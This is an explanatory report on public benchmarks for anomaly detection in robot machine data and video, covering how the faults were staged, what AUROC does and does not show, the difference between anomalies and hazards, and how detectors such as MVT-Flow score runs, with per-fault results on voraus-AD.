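# Benchmarks for anomaly detection in robot operation data and their limits for safety monitoring

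## Robot data, anomalies and safety monitors

Anomaly detection in robotics is the automatic search for moments when a robot departs from its usual operation. A detector is a program that learns the usual pattern from recordings and raises an alarm when a new recording does not fit. It may be used to catch a worn joint or a failed grip on a production line, or to protect people working beside the robot. Researchers compare detectors by running them on public datasets of robot recordings. Most of the faults in these datasets are staged failures, which people caused on purpose or created by editing a recording. Natural failures, which happen by themselves during ordinary operation, teleoperation or testing, are harder to collect.

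Papers in this field often cite human safety as a reason for the work. That suggests using a detector as a safety monitor, a component that watches a robot in operation and triggers a stop, a safe state or a call for help. This report examines what a good benchmark score can show about a safety monitor.

### What one run looks like

A run, also called a sample or an episode, is one recorded execution of a task. *The voraus-AD Dataset for Anomaly Detection in Robot Applications* (Brockmann, Rudolph and colleagues, 2023) describes a typical run. An arm with six joints and a vacuum gripper moves to a scanning position above a conveyor belt and locates a can with its built-in camera. It then lowers, grips the can, lifts it, swings across, sets it down at a fixed spot and rises again. This takes about 11 seconds. The dataset contains 130 signals for the run, each sampled 500 times a second, which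 amounts to about 700,000 numbers. The signals include each joint's commanded and measured position, speed and torque (turning force), as well as its motor's currents and voltages. Signals like these, which a robot records about itself without extra sensors, are called machine data.

The curves from normal runs nearly coincide for the first 4.5 seconds, then spread out because the can sits in a different place each time and the arm has to reach for it. A detector has to tolerate this spread and still detect faults within it, even though a fault's effect on the signals may be slight. When the gripper loses the can mid-movement, the fourth joint's position, speed and motor current look unchanged to the eye. The joint's torque sensor, however, registers a short oscillation at 8.6 seconds and then a lower load for most of a second, because the arm no longer carries the can.

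Machine data contain only what reaches the joints, so a camera is added to record the surroundings. In *Multimodal Anomaly Detection for Human-Robot Interaction*, Ribeiro, Antypas and colleagues (2026) filmed people handing a cup to a robot arm and taking it back, and kept the 17 failures that occurred. In some of them a second person walked into the scene, which no joint sensor would register. In another the arm ran into its joint limits, and a detector that used both torque and video showed the strain more clearly than one that used video alone. Seventeen failures are too few to measure much, but they illustrate why people combine machine data with video.

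Bedi (2026), in *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?*, measured the difference using a simulated two-armed robot. He collected runs that the robot's own check had passed as successes, some of them wrongly, and trained one detector on joint velocities and another on the final camera image. When the task was to pass a cube from one arm to the other, the joint detector caught 97% of the false successes and the camera detector 99%. When the task was to insert a peg, the joint detector caught 65% and the camera detector 94%. Even the 65% may not hold on a real robot, because the velocity differences behind it were around one part in a thousand and Bedi expects sensor noise to hide them.

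### Why detectors learn from normal runs

Brockmann and colleagues give two reasons why training a fault detector on examples of faults seldom works. A newly installed robot has no recorded faults. Even after it accumulates some, nobody can be sure the record is complete, because parts wear, surroundings change, and one small error can cause others several steps later in the process.

Most detectors get normal-only training, which means they learn only from fault-free runs. Papers call this semi-supervised or unsupervised anomaly detection, or, as in *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), a one-class problem. It suits robots that learned their task from human demonstrations. Such a robot runs on a policy, a learned program that turns its observations into actions, and each run of the policy is a rollout. *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (Rolland, Mayran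 de Chamisso and Mouret, 2026) points out that the demonstrations used to train the policy can also define what is normal. *Reliable Robotic Task Execution in the Face of Anomalies* (2025) concludes that a detector should flag any deviation, since nobody can foresee every anomalous scenario.

A detector trained only on normal runs does not learn which departures from them matter. In *WAtcher*, Shan, Ma and colleagues (2026) deliberately created risky examples as well. They disturbed expert movements in two simulators and on a real robot arm, executed the results, and labelled what happened. This produced 25,434 short windows of motion, of which 7,392 were risky. A detector trained on such data can learn to recognise danger, though what it learns is presumably shaped by the kinds of danger the researchers thought to construct.

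### From signals to alarm

The crudest way to check the recording of the lost can is to compare it with every stored normal run and take the distance to the nearest one. Brockmann and colleagues' detector, MVT-Flow, instead estimates how probable the recording would be if it came from the same source as the normal runs. Both methods produce an anomaly score, a number that is higher the less a run or moment resembles the training data.

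The monitor raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Brockmann and colleagues suggest deciding first how many false alarms are acceptable. An operator who accepts a false alarm on one normal run in fifty sets the threshold at the score that 2% of normal runs exceed. This requires no faulty runs, but it leaves the rate of missed faults unknown.

Some systems add another step here. Rolland and colleagues' system scores camera images. When a score passes the threshold, the system sends the image, a reference image from a demonstration and a map of the suspicious region to a vision-language model, which interprets pictures and text together. The robot carries on if the model classifies the deviation as no threat to the task.

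After a monitor detects an anomaly, the system has to respond. *Anomaly detection for generic failure monitoring in robotic assembly, screwing and manipulation* (2025) mentions failsafe behaviours and recovery strategies. In simulations by Shan and colleagues, the arm backs away towards an earlier position, and three rejected movements in a row trigger a protective stop.

How effective the response is depends on the detection delay, the time from the start of an anomaly to the alarm. MVT-Flow needs only 13 milliseconds of computation, but its input is the complete recording, so it can classify a run only after the run has ended. That is soon enough to pull a damaged can off the line, but too late to help a person whom the arm struck eight seconds into the run. The detector of Shan and colleagues instead scores each short stretch of movement before the robot executes it.

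### Ten runs and their scores

Suppose a detector scores ten test runs, six normal and four anomalous. The normal runs score 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 and 8, and the anomalous runs score 4, 7, 9 and 12. Because the two groups overlap, every threshold misses an anomalous run, flags a normal one, or both.

| Alarm if score is above | True positive rate | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 of 4 (100%) | 3 of 6 (50%) | 4 of 7 (57%) |
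| 6 | 3 of 4 (75%) | 1 of 6 (17%) | 3 of 4 (75%) |
| 8 | 2 of 4 (50%) | 0 of 6 (0%) | 2 of 2 (100%) |

The true positive rate is the share of anomalous runs that raise an alarm, and the false positive rate is the share of normal runs that do. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and it depends on the proportion of anomalous runs as well as on the detector. The base rate, which is the share of runs in real operation that contain an anomaly, should be far below four in ten for any working robot. At a realistic base rate, precision would therefore be much lower than on data where four runs in ten are anomalous.

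Plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every possible threshold gives the ROC curve, short for receiver operating characteristic. The area under it is the AUROC, and there is an easier way to compute it. Pair each anomalous run with each normal run, which makes 4 × 6 = 24 pairs, and count the pairs in which the anomalous run has the higher score. Here there are 20, so

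AUROC = P(score of a random anomaly > score of a random normal run) = 20/24 ≈ 0.83,

with ties counting half. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Brockmann and colleagues chose AUROC as their main measure because it depends neither on the number of anomalies in the test set nor on any particular threshold.

The second advantage is also a weakness, because a detector on a working robot has to use a particular threshold. Another detector might give one normal run the highest score of all ten and rank the four anomalies directly below it, above the other five normal runs. It would also rank the anomaly higher in 20 of the 24 pairs. But at a threshold that avoids false alarms on every normal run, it would catch none of the anomalies, while the first detector would catch half. *A novel method for interrogating receiver operating characteristic curves*, a paper about medical tests,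 illustrates the same point with three differently shaped curves that have the same AUROC.

### Anomaly, task failure and hazard

The example did not specify what was wrong with the four anomalous runs. An anomaly is any departure, harmful or not, from what a dataset defines as normal operation. If someone leaves an unfamiliar mug in view of the camera, the anomaly score can rise even though the can arrives where it should and nobody is in danger. Rolland and colleagues give the example of a fly landing on the table, and their recordings include a person walking past in the background. Schneider, Welte and Rayyes (2026), in *RAFAIL*, also warn that detectors of unfamiliar input may respond to harmless changes in the scene. They address this by monitoring only the relationships that matter to the task, such as the one between the gripper and the object.

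A task failure is a run in which the robot does not achieve what it was meant to do. If an arm behind a fence drops its can, the task fails, but nobody is within reach to be hit. The drop would also count as an anomaly in the voraus-AD dataset, but only because its makers kept such runs out of the normal data. If grips slip every week on a line and nobody removes those runs from the training recordings, the detector learns to treat a dropped can as normal. Bedi's false successes could leave such runs in the training data unnoticed.

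A hazard is a situation that could injure someone or cause serious damage, whether or not the task succeeds. For example, a robot arm may follow its usual path at its usual speed while a person's hand is in the way. The machine data match the training runs until the moment of contact, and if the person pulls back in time, the run ends as a success. A camera would record the hand, but if people often reached into the workspace while the training data were being collected, a hand there would also count as normal in those data.

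Shan and colleagues built cases of this kind, such as a knife moving towards a person's hand, and note that no contact threshold captures them. They also state that task failure alone is not a hazard. But they label a window risky whenever an object slips and drops, so their category is wider than the one used here and would include the can behind the fence. The European Commission's *Annexes to COM(2021)202* (2021), part of a proposed law on machinery, defines a hazard more narrowly, as a potential source of injury or damage to health.

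Datasets do not always distinguish anomalies from failures, so a method designed to detect one can be tested against labels for the other. *RoboVAD* (2026), a benchmark of robot-arm videos, labels physical manipulation failures, but the detectors it tests look for visual anomalies. A detector therefore loses points if it correctly flags a visual anomaly, such as an unexpected mug, when the manipulation has not failed.

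### The safety functions a robot already has

Collaborative robots, which are built to share a workspace with people, already have certified safety functions. These are protective functions, such as a force limit or an emergency stop, that engineers build and assess to a safety standard. According to DGUV, the German statutory accident insurers' association, collaborative robots that rely on limiting power and force usually need safe monitoring of speed, position, and force or torque, in addition to obligatory functions such as the emergency stop.

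Universal Robots' *Safety Functions Table* lists the functions that limit the speed of each joint, the force at the tool and elbow, and the arm's momentum, power, stopping time and stopping distance on a current product. If the robot exceeds a limit, or the safety system finds a fault in itself, the robot stops and the drives lose power. A separate input lets an external protective device trigger a stop when, for example, somebody steps into a guarded area. For each function, the manufacturer gives a rate of dangerous failures below 1.8 in ten million hours, or less than one in 600 years of continuous running.

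No learned detector discussed so far comes with a figure of that sort. Certified safety functions and learned detectors also work on different quantities. A certified limit applies to a physical quantity, in newtons or millimetres per second, and people set it from a risk assessment of the installation, as European Union law also requires. A detector's threshold applies to a measure of unfamiliarity, which has no fixed relation to harm. However, the certified functions have no information about the task. Universal Robots' *Safety Related Functions and Interfaces* states that the safety system neither protects nor monitors the end effector, the tool on the end of the arm, so it cannot detect that the gripper has lost its can. A force limit is also the same whether the gripper holds a sponge or a knife.

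Brockmann and colleagues designed the voraus-AD benchmark around anomalies too subtle for the robot's own safety system, because large deviations are easy to detect and already trip that system. The anomalies include collisions with a loosely hanging cable, which barely shows in the signals but could become a serious danger if it tangled. A good score on voraus-AD is therefore evidence that a detector can catch events the built-in protection misses, but not that it could replace that protection.

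Anyone who wants to rely on a detector for safety has to justify doing so, usually with a safety case. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes a safety case as documented evidence and a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a stated environment. An AUROC can be included as evidence that a detector ranked one dataset's anomalies above its normal runs, but the safety case has to support the claim that the monitor will stop a particular robot at a particular site before it hurts someone.

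## How faults are staged and recorded on industrial arms

An AUROC describes how well a detector ranks one particular collection of faults, so it matters where the faults came from. Leporowski, Tola and colleagues (2021), in *AURSAD*, found faulty data hard to get from factories because most recordings of their robots show normal operation. Mascolini, Gaiardelli and colleagues (2023), in *Robotic Arm Dataset (RoAD)*, add that faults are also hard to label because what counts as normal depends on the context. Researchers have therefore produced most of the faults recorded on industrial arms themselves, usually by setting up an industrial task in a laboratory and deliberately disrupting it.

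The two main public datasets of staged faults on industrial arms are AURSAD, for screwdriving, and voraus-AD, for pick-and-place. Their papers describe how the faults were staged in enough detail for readers to judge what a detector could learn from them.

### Screws, washers and empty holes

AURSAD contains recordings of a UR3e, a small collaborative arm from Universal Robots, fitted with an electric screwdriver. The arm works between two metal plates, each with 92 threaded holes. In one run it loosens a screw from one plate, carries it across and tightens it into the other. The arm and screwdriver together supply 125 usable signals, sampled 100 times a second.

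Of the 2,045 runs, 1,420 are normal and 625 contain one of four faults. In 183 of the faulty runs, the researchers laid a washer over the hole to simulate an unwanted part in the assembly. Another 221 use screws with damaged threads, and in 218 the screw is missing. The fourth fault is a damaged hole, which the researchers made with a file or with a hammer and chisel. Only three runs contain it, which is too few to be useful, and the team left them out of its own experiments.

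The 221 damaged-screw runs come from ten screws, so each screw appears about 22 times on average. Leporowski and colleagues filed the threads down "quite aggressively" to make the damaged screws easier to tell from good ones. A real batch of bad screws would presumably include many with slighter damage. Even the heavy damage is hard to recognise. In *Detecting Faults during Automatic Screwdriving* (Leporowski, Tola and colleagues, 2021), the same team trained two classifiers on labelled examples of the faults, which is an easier problem than training only on normal runs. The better classifier reached an F1 score of 0.51 on damaged screws, compared with 0.79 on washers and 0.94 on missing screws. F1 combines precision and the true positive rate, and its maximum is 1.

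The missing-screw runs include both staged and natural faults. In most of them, the robot moves above the screw it should loosen, waits 50 milliseconds, leaves without it and then tries to tighten a screw it doesn't have into the next hole. In the others, the screwdriver failed to loosen the screw. Leporowski and colleagues kept all of these natural failures but gave them the same label as the staged ones, so the labels can't be used to test whether a detector finds them as easily.

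Staged and natural failures may differ, because the robot skips the loosening step in a staged run but attempts it and fails in a natural failure. A detector given the complete run could therefore react to the skipped step before the arm reaches the empty hole. The classifiers could not do this, because the team gave them only the movement and tightening phases. Anyone who uses the full recordings would need to restrict the input in the same way.

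Leporowski and colleagues guarded against another shortcut. The arm moves differently for each hole, so if the missing screws always sat in the same columns, a model could learn to recognize those columns from the arm's movement instead of using the torque. To prevent this, they placed anomalies at every nth hole with varying starting points, in the first few holes of a sequence, or at random. They also had the arm work through the plates in two orders, one spiral and one horizontal.

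Leporowski and colleagues knew of only one other public screwdriving dataset, from a group called The Manipulation Lab. It has 1,862 runs, 291 of them anomalous, but only 17 signals.

### Twelve ways to disturb a pick-and-place arm

Brockmann and colleagues objected that AURSAD's faults are all specific to screwdriving. For voraus-AD, they had a robot move a can from a conveyor, and staged faults in the arm, the gripper, the can and the surroundings. After each run, the robot picks the can up again and puts it down at a random position, and the conveyor carries it back to the start. This step is not recorded, but it creates the variation in the normal data.

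The team first recorded 948 normal runs for training. It then recorded the test set, alternating between faulty runs (755 in total) and normal ones (419). Recording the training runs first imitates a new installation. Because the faulty and normal test runs come from the same period, a detector cannot distinguish them from a slow change in the robot alone.

| Fault | What the researchers did | Runs |
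|---|---|---|
| Extra weight on the arm | Attached 115, 231 or 500 g to one of the six axes | 156 |
| Extra friction | Strapped foam across a joint, at two strengths | 144 |
| Miscommutation | Entered a wrong motor calibration in the firmware | 89 |
| Wrong can weight | Used cans of 41 to 448 g instead of 241 g | 80 |
| Lost can | Opened the gripper during the movement | 74 |
| Collision with foam | Put foam blocks of two sizes in the way | 72 |
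| Collision with cables | Hung cables of two types in the way | 48 |
| Unstable platform | Released the platform's brakes and put foam under it | 37 |
| Collision with cardboard | Put empty cartons in the way | 22 |
| Unusual gripping position | Added a time delay in the software | 12 |
| Missed grip | Switched the gripper off | 11 |
| Cable left on the arm | Fixed a cable along the arm with ties | 10 |

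Wear was the hardest fault to stage because the researchers had to produce it quickly and without permanent damage. A worn gear has more friction, so the controller raises the motor current, and with it the torque, to keep the arm on its path at the planned speed. Foam pressed against the outside of a joint has the same effect. Brockmann and colleagues point out that changing a joint's maximum speed, as earlier work had done, would not reproduce this effect.

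Worn electrical or magnetic parts make the motor less efficient without adding friction. To imitate this wear, the team altered the commutation, the process that steers current through the motor's windings as the rotor turns. If the firmware uses the wrong rotor angle, less of the current helps turn the rotor. The motor then draws more current for the same torque, but the arm still moves normally.

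The recordings of gripper faults may reflect how the researchers staged them. A dirty or defective vacuum gripper can lose a can while the vacuum is still on, but in the staged runs the program opens the gripper or never switches it on. The dataset includes the current through the robot's inputs and outputs. If switching the gripper affects that current, a detector could respond to the current instead of the missing can. Researchers could test this by removing the signal and scoring the detectors again.

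The number of runs also varies widely between fault types. Brockmann and colleagues recommend calculating an AUROC for each of the twelve types and averaging them, so that the common types do not dominate. But the three rarest types then determine a quarter of the average, although they have only 33 runs between them, about 4% of the anomalies. If a detector ranks nine of the ten runs with a cable on the arm above every normal run, and the tenth below every normal run, that one run lowers its AUROC for the fault from 1 to 0.9.

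A detector that caught the fault in all ten runs could still miss many such faults. If the runs were independent, a detector that misses 26% of them would still catch all ten about one time in twenty. The ten runs probably contain less information than ten independent runs would, since the dataset lists only one variant of this fault and the runs look like repeats of a single set-up.

### Choices that shape the scores

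AURSAD uses screws with exaggerated damage, while voraus-AD uses faults chosen because the robot's safety system would not catch them. The difficulty of each benchmark therefore depends on how strong its faults were made, and we cannot infer from either dataset how strong faults are in a factory. Nor can we use an AUROC of 0.9 for friction to predict what share of worn gearboxes a detector would catch. It would be more useful to report the smallest disturbance that a detector finds reliably, which researchers could work out from voraus-AD because its labels include the different weights and friction levels.

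The preference for subtle faults also limits which collisions are staged. The arm hits foam, cables and empty cartons, which are light, and in some runs it only brushes against them. These collisions test sensitivity well without hurting anyone. But a person's arm or head has a different mass and stiffness, and a hard impact might trip the built-in protection before a learned detector made any difference. I would therefore be wary of anyone who quoted the collision scores as evidence about people.

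Before each recording, the team let the robot warm up for half an hour to exclude temperature effects. This makes the data cleaner but removes an ordinary source of false alarms. Grease is stiffer when it is cold, so a robot that has stood still over a weekend needs more torque on Monday morning, much as it would with a worn gear. All 419 normal test runs come from a warm robot, so the false positive rate on them doesn't measure how often a detector would raise false alarms after a cold start.

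Another difference is that real wear develops over months, while the foam is either on the joint or off it for a whole run. The friction runs can show whether a detector separates a given amount of friction from none, but not how early it would detect a gearbox wearing out. For collisions, a safety monitor's detection delay matters most, but it can't be measured from voraus-AD's labels, which mark a complete run as anomalous without giving the moment of impact. Brockmann and colleagues explain that many of their faults have effects that build up or fade gradually, so nobody could determine the exact period. Where a fault has a clear beginning, a person can mark it, as an operator did for the recordings in *Anomaly detection for generic failure monitoring in robotic assembly, screwing and manipulation*.

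### Do the faults occur elsewhere?

All of the data in voraus-AD comes from one model of arm doing one task. Brockmann and colleagues argue that evaluations on the dataset transfer to other robot applications, because seven of the twelve fault types, including collisions and wear, can also occur there.

Any arm can wear out or hit something, but a detector picks up wear only as a change in the signals relative to their normal spread, which depends on the task. In voraus-AD, the signals normally vary little during the first 4.5 seconds, before the arm reaches for the can, so normal variation is less likely to mask a worn joint. If a robot's movements varied from the start, the same wear could be much harder to find.

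RoAD allows a rough check because it includes extra weight and collisions on a different arm. Mascolini and colleagues used a seven-jointed KUKA arm in a research production line at the University of Verona. They fitted a motion sensor to every joint and a meter to the power supply, and had the arm move a toy brick weighing about 20 g between a pallet and a storage area. Someone interfered with the arm by hand to create collisions. The team added extra weight by attaching 750 g to the end of the arm, although the controller's settings allowed at most 500 g. In a third set of recordings, the arm ran at 50% or 75% of its usual speed, with occasional collisions.

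On the extra weight, a nearest-neighbour detector had an AUROC of 0.47 and an autoencoder 0.39. An AUROC below 0.5 means that recordings of the overloaded robot tended to get lower anomaly scores than normal recordings. On voraus-AD, the same two kinds of method had scored 0.75 and 0.94 on extra weight. An autoencoder is a network that compresses a recording and rebuilds it, and its anomaly score is the error in the rebuilt copy. Mascolini and colleagues suggest that the arm moved more slowly in the anomalous recordings, which made them easier to rebuild.

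The comparison is imperfect because the two datasets differ in their sensors and sampling rates, and RoAD's labels apply to moments while voraus-AD's apply to runs. RoAD's weight test also compares a single 31-minute recording with a separate 124-minute recording of normal operation, so any other difference between the two sessions can affect the score, including joint temperature, which is one of the recorded signals. Voraus-AD's alternating runs are a better design. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that a score for detecting extra weight in one dataset applies to extra weight in general. *FactoryNet* (2026), a large collection of robot data, gives another reason for caution, because fault patterns from an uncalibrated simulator did not help to detect faults on either of two real arms.

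### Recordings with people

In the datasets described so far, people appear only to cause faults. Other researchers have recorded people working next to the robot, which is closer to the situations a safety monitor has to handle. These datasets tend to be small, and the people in them are acting.

*Endowing Robots with Longer-term Autonomy by Recovering from External Disturbances in Manipulation* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2018) studies kitting, the job of collecting items into a package. A person put six household objects, one at a time, in front of a Baxter robot, which packed them into a box. The team asked five robotics researchers to play a bored, inattentive co-worker and watched what went wrong, rather than starting from a list of faults. People bumped into the arm, the gripper hit neighbouring objects, objects slipped, and sometimes the robot reached for something that was no longer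 there. The team published sensor signals and video of a wide range of anomalies and of the robot's recoveries from them.

This leaves more to chance than strapping foam to a joint, but Wu and colleagues concede that robotics researchers are biased about which anomalies they expect and therefore discover. They also deliberately provoked the same kinds of anomaly at chosen points in the task to get enough data for training and testing. During one of these experiments, the robot had 11 unplanned breakdowns. In some, sensor cables restricted the gripper, and in others an electrical overload stopped parts of the robot. Wu and colleagues did not count these as failures of their recovery system. That is reasonable in a study of recovery, but a monitor in a warehouse would have to handle such events.

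*An experimental comparison of anomaly detection methods for collaborative robot manipulators*, by Graabæk, Ancker and colleagues, comes with a dataset of outside disturbances on a UR5e arm, which staff at Universal Robots helped make. According to TuLAUT, an online list of datasets, the dataset has 600 normal runs and 80 disturbed ones. It includes joint and force signals and the time the robot spent in each step of its program.

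*LiHRA* (2025) covers collisions between a robot and a person. It contains laser-scanner recordings of three activities: handing over objects, polishing objects that the robot holds out, and being near the robot while it moves. Each activity has a safe version and one that ends in a collision, for which the actor was told to behave as if the robot had struck by accident. In both the handover and polishing scenarios, two objects go well and the collision comes with the third. With so few scenarios, a model could learn to associate the third object with a collision. AURSAD varies the position of its anomalies to avoid this kind of regularity.

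*RoHuCAD* records three people assembling electronic devices in a workshop with a collaborative arm and a mobile robot. Three depth cameras film them at six frames a second. The labels give the start and end of each event and the person involved. Some describe unsafe behaviour, such as standing with one's back to a moving robot, looking at a phone or blocking the mobile robot's path. Others describe poses, including squatting, waving and raising both hands.

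In this dataset, a person can be in danger while the robots work perfectly, so the unsafe-behaviour labels come closer to marking hazards than anything in voraus-AD. The poses are anomalies only because the dataset defines them that way, and a detector that flagged every squat would be a nuisance in a real workshop. The dataset has only two eight-minute recordings, which follow mostly the same script, so it is enough for trying out a system but far too small for estimating how often the system would miss a person in danger.

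### Newer collections and real breakdowns

Public datasets have continued to appear, and their faults are still usually staged. *METALLICADOUR* (Soualhi, Soualhi and colleagues, 2023) contains current, vibration, force and torque measurements from a robot that machines aluminium parts. *LiRAnomaly* (2025) consists of camera images of a Franka arm doing pick-and-place, with 31,642 normal frames and 5,434 anomalous ones in four classes. The camera never moves and the lighting is constant, which removes many of the harmless changes that cause false alarms in video.

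The largest new collections reuse the older ones. *FactoryBench* (2026) combines AURSAD and voraus-AD with new recordings of deliberately injected faults. *FactoryNet* also includes both datasets and adds 27 types of injected fault on two real arms, as well as simulated faults. *FactoryNet* excludes simulated faults that left no measurable trace, and acknowledges that this favours faults that are easier to detect. A larger collection can therefore keep the limits of the older data, such as the ten filed screws, and add new biases.

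Some data come from real breakdowns. *Geometric Attractor Monitoring* (Bonsergent-Brachet, Read and Abboud, 2026) used recordings from 21 of the about 5,000 robots in the carmaker Renault's fleet. The recordings cover up to three years of production. Sixteen of the robots had no documented mechanical problem, and five broke down on known dates.

Unlike voraus-AD, these data contain only one signal per joint, the difference between commanded and measured torque, stored five times a second. The robots switch abruptly between waiting, moving fast and holding loads, and the data do not label these modes. According to Bonsergent-Brachet and colleagues, collecting data from the whole fleet would currently cost too much in storage and infrastructure. A detector that relies on 130 signals at 500 Hz could not run on these recordings.

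Bonsergent-Brachet and colleagues wanted an indicator that rises as a robot wears out. They recorded which combinations of three successive readings occurred while a joint was healthy, then measured how often new combinations appeared later. They tested this method on the Renault robots and on a simulated system in which damage grew at a steady rate. They scored the indicator on how consistently it moved in one direction over time, where 1 means it never reversed. It scored 0.998 on the simulated damage and 0.61 on the real breakdowns, compared with 0.986 and 0.42 for a standard autoencoder.

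The size of the gap is uncertain because the simulated system is a set of equations rather than a robot arm, and five breakdowns is a small sample. But the direction is what one would expect if artificial damage is more regular than real damage. The ranking of the methods also changed. Isolation Forest, a common detector, narrowly came first overall on the simulation but third on the real robots. Bonsergent-Brachet and colleagues attribute this to the smoothness of the simulated damage, whereas real signals contain passing noise and sudden shocks. Other researchers cannot easily check the result because the Renault recordings are proprietary, and the public code comes with the simulated system instead.

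## How detectors learn normal operation, and their scores

Detectors for machine data model normal runs in very different ways, and the faults they find differ too.

### What the detectors learn

A nearest-neighbour detector has no model beyond the recordings themselves. The version that Brockmann and colleagues tested measures the distance between two runs by adding up their differences over all signals and moments, which gives every signal the same importance, however noisy. The detector also handles the can's random position poorly, because a normal run with the can in an unfamiliar place may differ from every stored run by more than a slightly faulty run would.

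Principal component analysis (PCA) relies on a robot's signals changing together. When a joint speeds up, its torque, current and power all change. PCA finds a limited number of patterns that, added together in different proportions, reproduce most of the variation in the normal runs. The detector rebuilds a new run from these patterns, and the anomaly score measures the part they cannot reproduce. Brockmann and colleagues kept 90 patterns, which covered 81% of the variation.

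An autoencoder also scores a run by how badly it rebuilds the run, but it uses a neural network, which can learn more complicated relationships than sums of fixed patterns. A variational autoencoder compresses each input into a probability distribution instead of a single code, and training keeps these distributions close to a standard bell curve. All autoencoder detectors depend on the network rebuilding unfamiliar data badly. In the RoAD dataset, however, recordings of the overloaded arm were easier to rebuild than normal ones.

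A hidden Markov model treats the task as a sequence of a few states, each with its own typical signal values. It learns these states without state labels, though they may roughly match phases such as lowering the gripper or swinging across. On voraus-AD, a standard statistical criterion selected seven states. The detector estimates which state the robot is in and measures how far the new readings lie from that state's usual distribution. A torque that is normal while the arm lifts can therefore count as anomalous while it waits.

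Normalizing flows, such as MVT-Flow, estimate how probable a complete recording is. They transform the data in reversible steps until the normal runs follow a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, under which the probability of any point is easy to calculate. Adjusting that probability for how much the steps stretched or squeezed the data gives the probability of the original recording.

### MVT-Flow step by step

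The principle is easiest to see with a single number. Suppose that a torque reading x averages 20 newton metres in normal runs, with a standard deviation of 2. The flow has to learn a scaling term s and a shift t:

z = x · eˢ + t

With s = −ln 2 ≈ −0.69 and t = −10, this becomes z = (x − 20)/2, so the normal readings now have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The anomaly score is the negative log-likelihood, which, apart from a constant that affects every reading equally, is

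score = ½z² − s

| Reading (newton metres) | z | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 23 | 1.5 | 1.82 |
| 26 | 3 | 5.19 |

Training adjusts s and t to minimise the average score of the normal data. If the score were only ½z², training would multiply every reading by almost zero, which would put normal and faulty readings alike at the centre of the bell curve. Subtracting s prevents this. For example, dividing by 20 instead of 2 makes z tiny but raises the average score of normal readings from 1.19 to about 3.0. Dividing by the true standard deviation gives the lowest average, so the flow learns how much the reading normally varies.

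A complete run at 100 readings a second contains about 1,100 moments and 130 signals. MVT-Flow sends this grid of numbers through four blocks, each of which does the following:

1. It puts the signals into a fixed random order and splits them into two halves of 65, x₁ and x₂.
2. A small network reads x₁ and calculates a scaling term and a shift for every number in x₂. The block applies them: y₂ = x₂ · e^s₁ + t₁.
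3. Another network reads y₂ and does the same for the first half: y₁ = x₁ · e^s₂ + t₂.
4. The block joins y₁ and y₂ and passes them on. The next block uses a different random order, so other combinations of signals influence each other.

The output of the last block is z, which has as many entries as the original recording. The score has the same form as before:

score = ½‖z‖² − Σs

Here ‖z‖² is the sum of the squared entries of z, and Σs is the sum of the scaling terms in all blocks. Converting a probability from z back to x generally requires the determinant of a large matrix of derivatives. Because each step changes one half of the data and leaves the other alone, the logarithm of that determinant is just Σs.

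Splitting the signals lets the flow take the other signals into account when it scores each one. Suppose the torque in the example averages 20 with a standard deviation of 2 when the arm moves slowly, and 26 with a standard deviation of 4 when it moves fast. If x₁ contains the speed, the network can use a different scale and shift for each case. A reading of 26 then scores 5.19 in a slow movement but only 1.39 in a fast one. However, the flow is less sensitive in fast movements, where a torque 6 newton metres above the average gives a z of 1.5 instead of 3.

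The networks inside the blocks also process readings across time. The first layer of each network takes in 13 readings spread over a quarter of a second, so it can respond to short patterns such as an oscillation.

Kang, You and colleagues (2025) point out in *A real-time anomaly detection method for robots* that flows of the type MVT-Flow builds on tend to assign high probabilities to data unlike anything in their training set. A detector with that tendency could give a strange recording a low anomaly score.

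### Scores by fault type on voraus-AD

Brockmann and colleagues trained seven detectors on the normal training runs and calculated an AUROC for each fault. The table shows five of them.

| Fault | Nearest neighbour | PCA | Auto-encoder | Hidden Markov model | MVT-Flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra friction | 0.748 | 0.764 | 0.894 | 0.880 | 0.966 |
| Miscommutation | 0.808 | 0.870 | 0.991 | 0.937 | 0.998 |
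| Missed grip | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.710 | 0.953 |
| Lost can | 0.687 | 0.701 | 0.726 | 0.888 | 0.962 |
| Extra weight on the arm | 0.750 | 0.792 | 0.935 | 0.896 | 0.941 |
| Collision with foam | 0.696 | 0.739 | 0.815 | 0.898 | 0.875 |
| Collision with cables | 0.745 | 0.757 | 0.796 | 0.918 | 0.847 |
| Collision with cardboard | 0.828 | 0.836 | 0.786 | 0.863 | 0.883 |
| Wrong can weight | 0.637 | 0.642 | 0.723 | 0.909 | 0.851 |
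| Cable left on the arm | 0.630 | 0.716 | 0.831 | 0.844 | 1.000 |
| Unusual gripping position | 0.934 | 0.921 | 0.888 | 0.918 | 1.000 |
| Unstable platform | 0.836 | 0.859 | 0.839 | 0.825 | 0.961 |
| Mean | 0.775 | 0.800 | 0.852 | 0.874 | 0.936 |

The other two detectors were a variational autoencoder with a memory for sequences, which averaged 0.867, and an older type of flow, which averaged 0.799. The comparison was slightly uneven because the variational autoencoder could not handle the full recordings and received only 10 readings a second.

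MVT-Flow has the highest mean and the best score on eight of the twelve faults. Its mean is 6 points higher than the hidden Markov model's, but about half of that lead comes from the three rarest faults (missed grips, the cable left on the arm and unusual gripping positions). Without those three, the means are 0.920 for MVT-Flow and 0.890 for the hidden Markov model.

The hidden Markov model is better than MVT-Flow at detecting wrong can weights and collisions with foam and cables. Brockmann and colleagues do not explain why. The other results fit badly with the idea that a short collision gets lost when MVT-Flow adds up its score over a complete run. A wrong can weight affects several seconds of the run, and MVT-Flow is much better than the hidden Markov model at finding lost cans, which also begin with a brief event.

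Someone choosing a detector by mean score would pick MVT-Flow, even though it is the weaker of the two on hanging cables, the fault that Brockmann and colleagues single out as a possible serious danger. The simplest methods, nearest neighbour and PCA, have the lowest means in the table, but they give every missed grip a higher anomaly score than any normal run.

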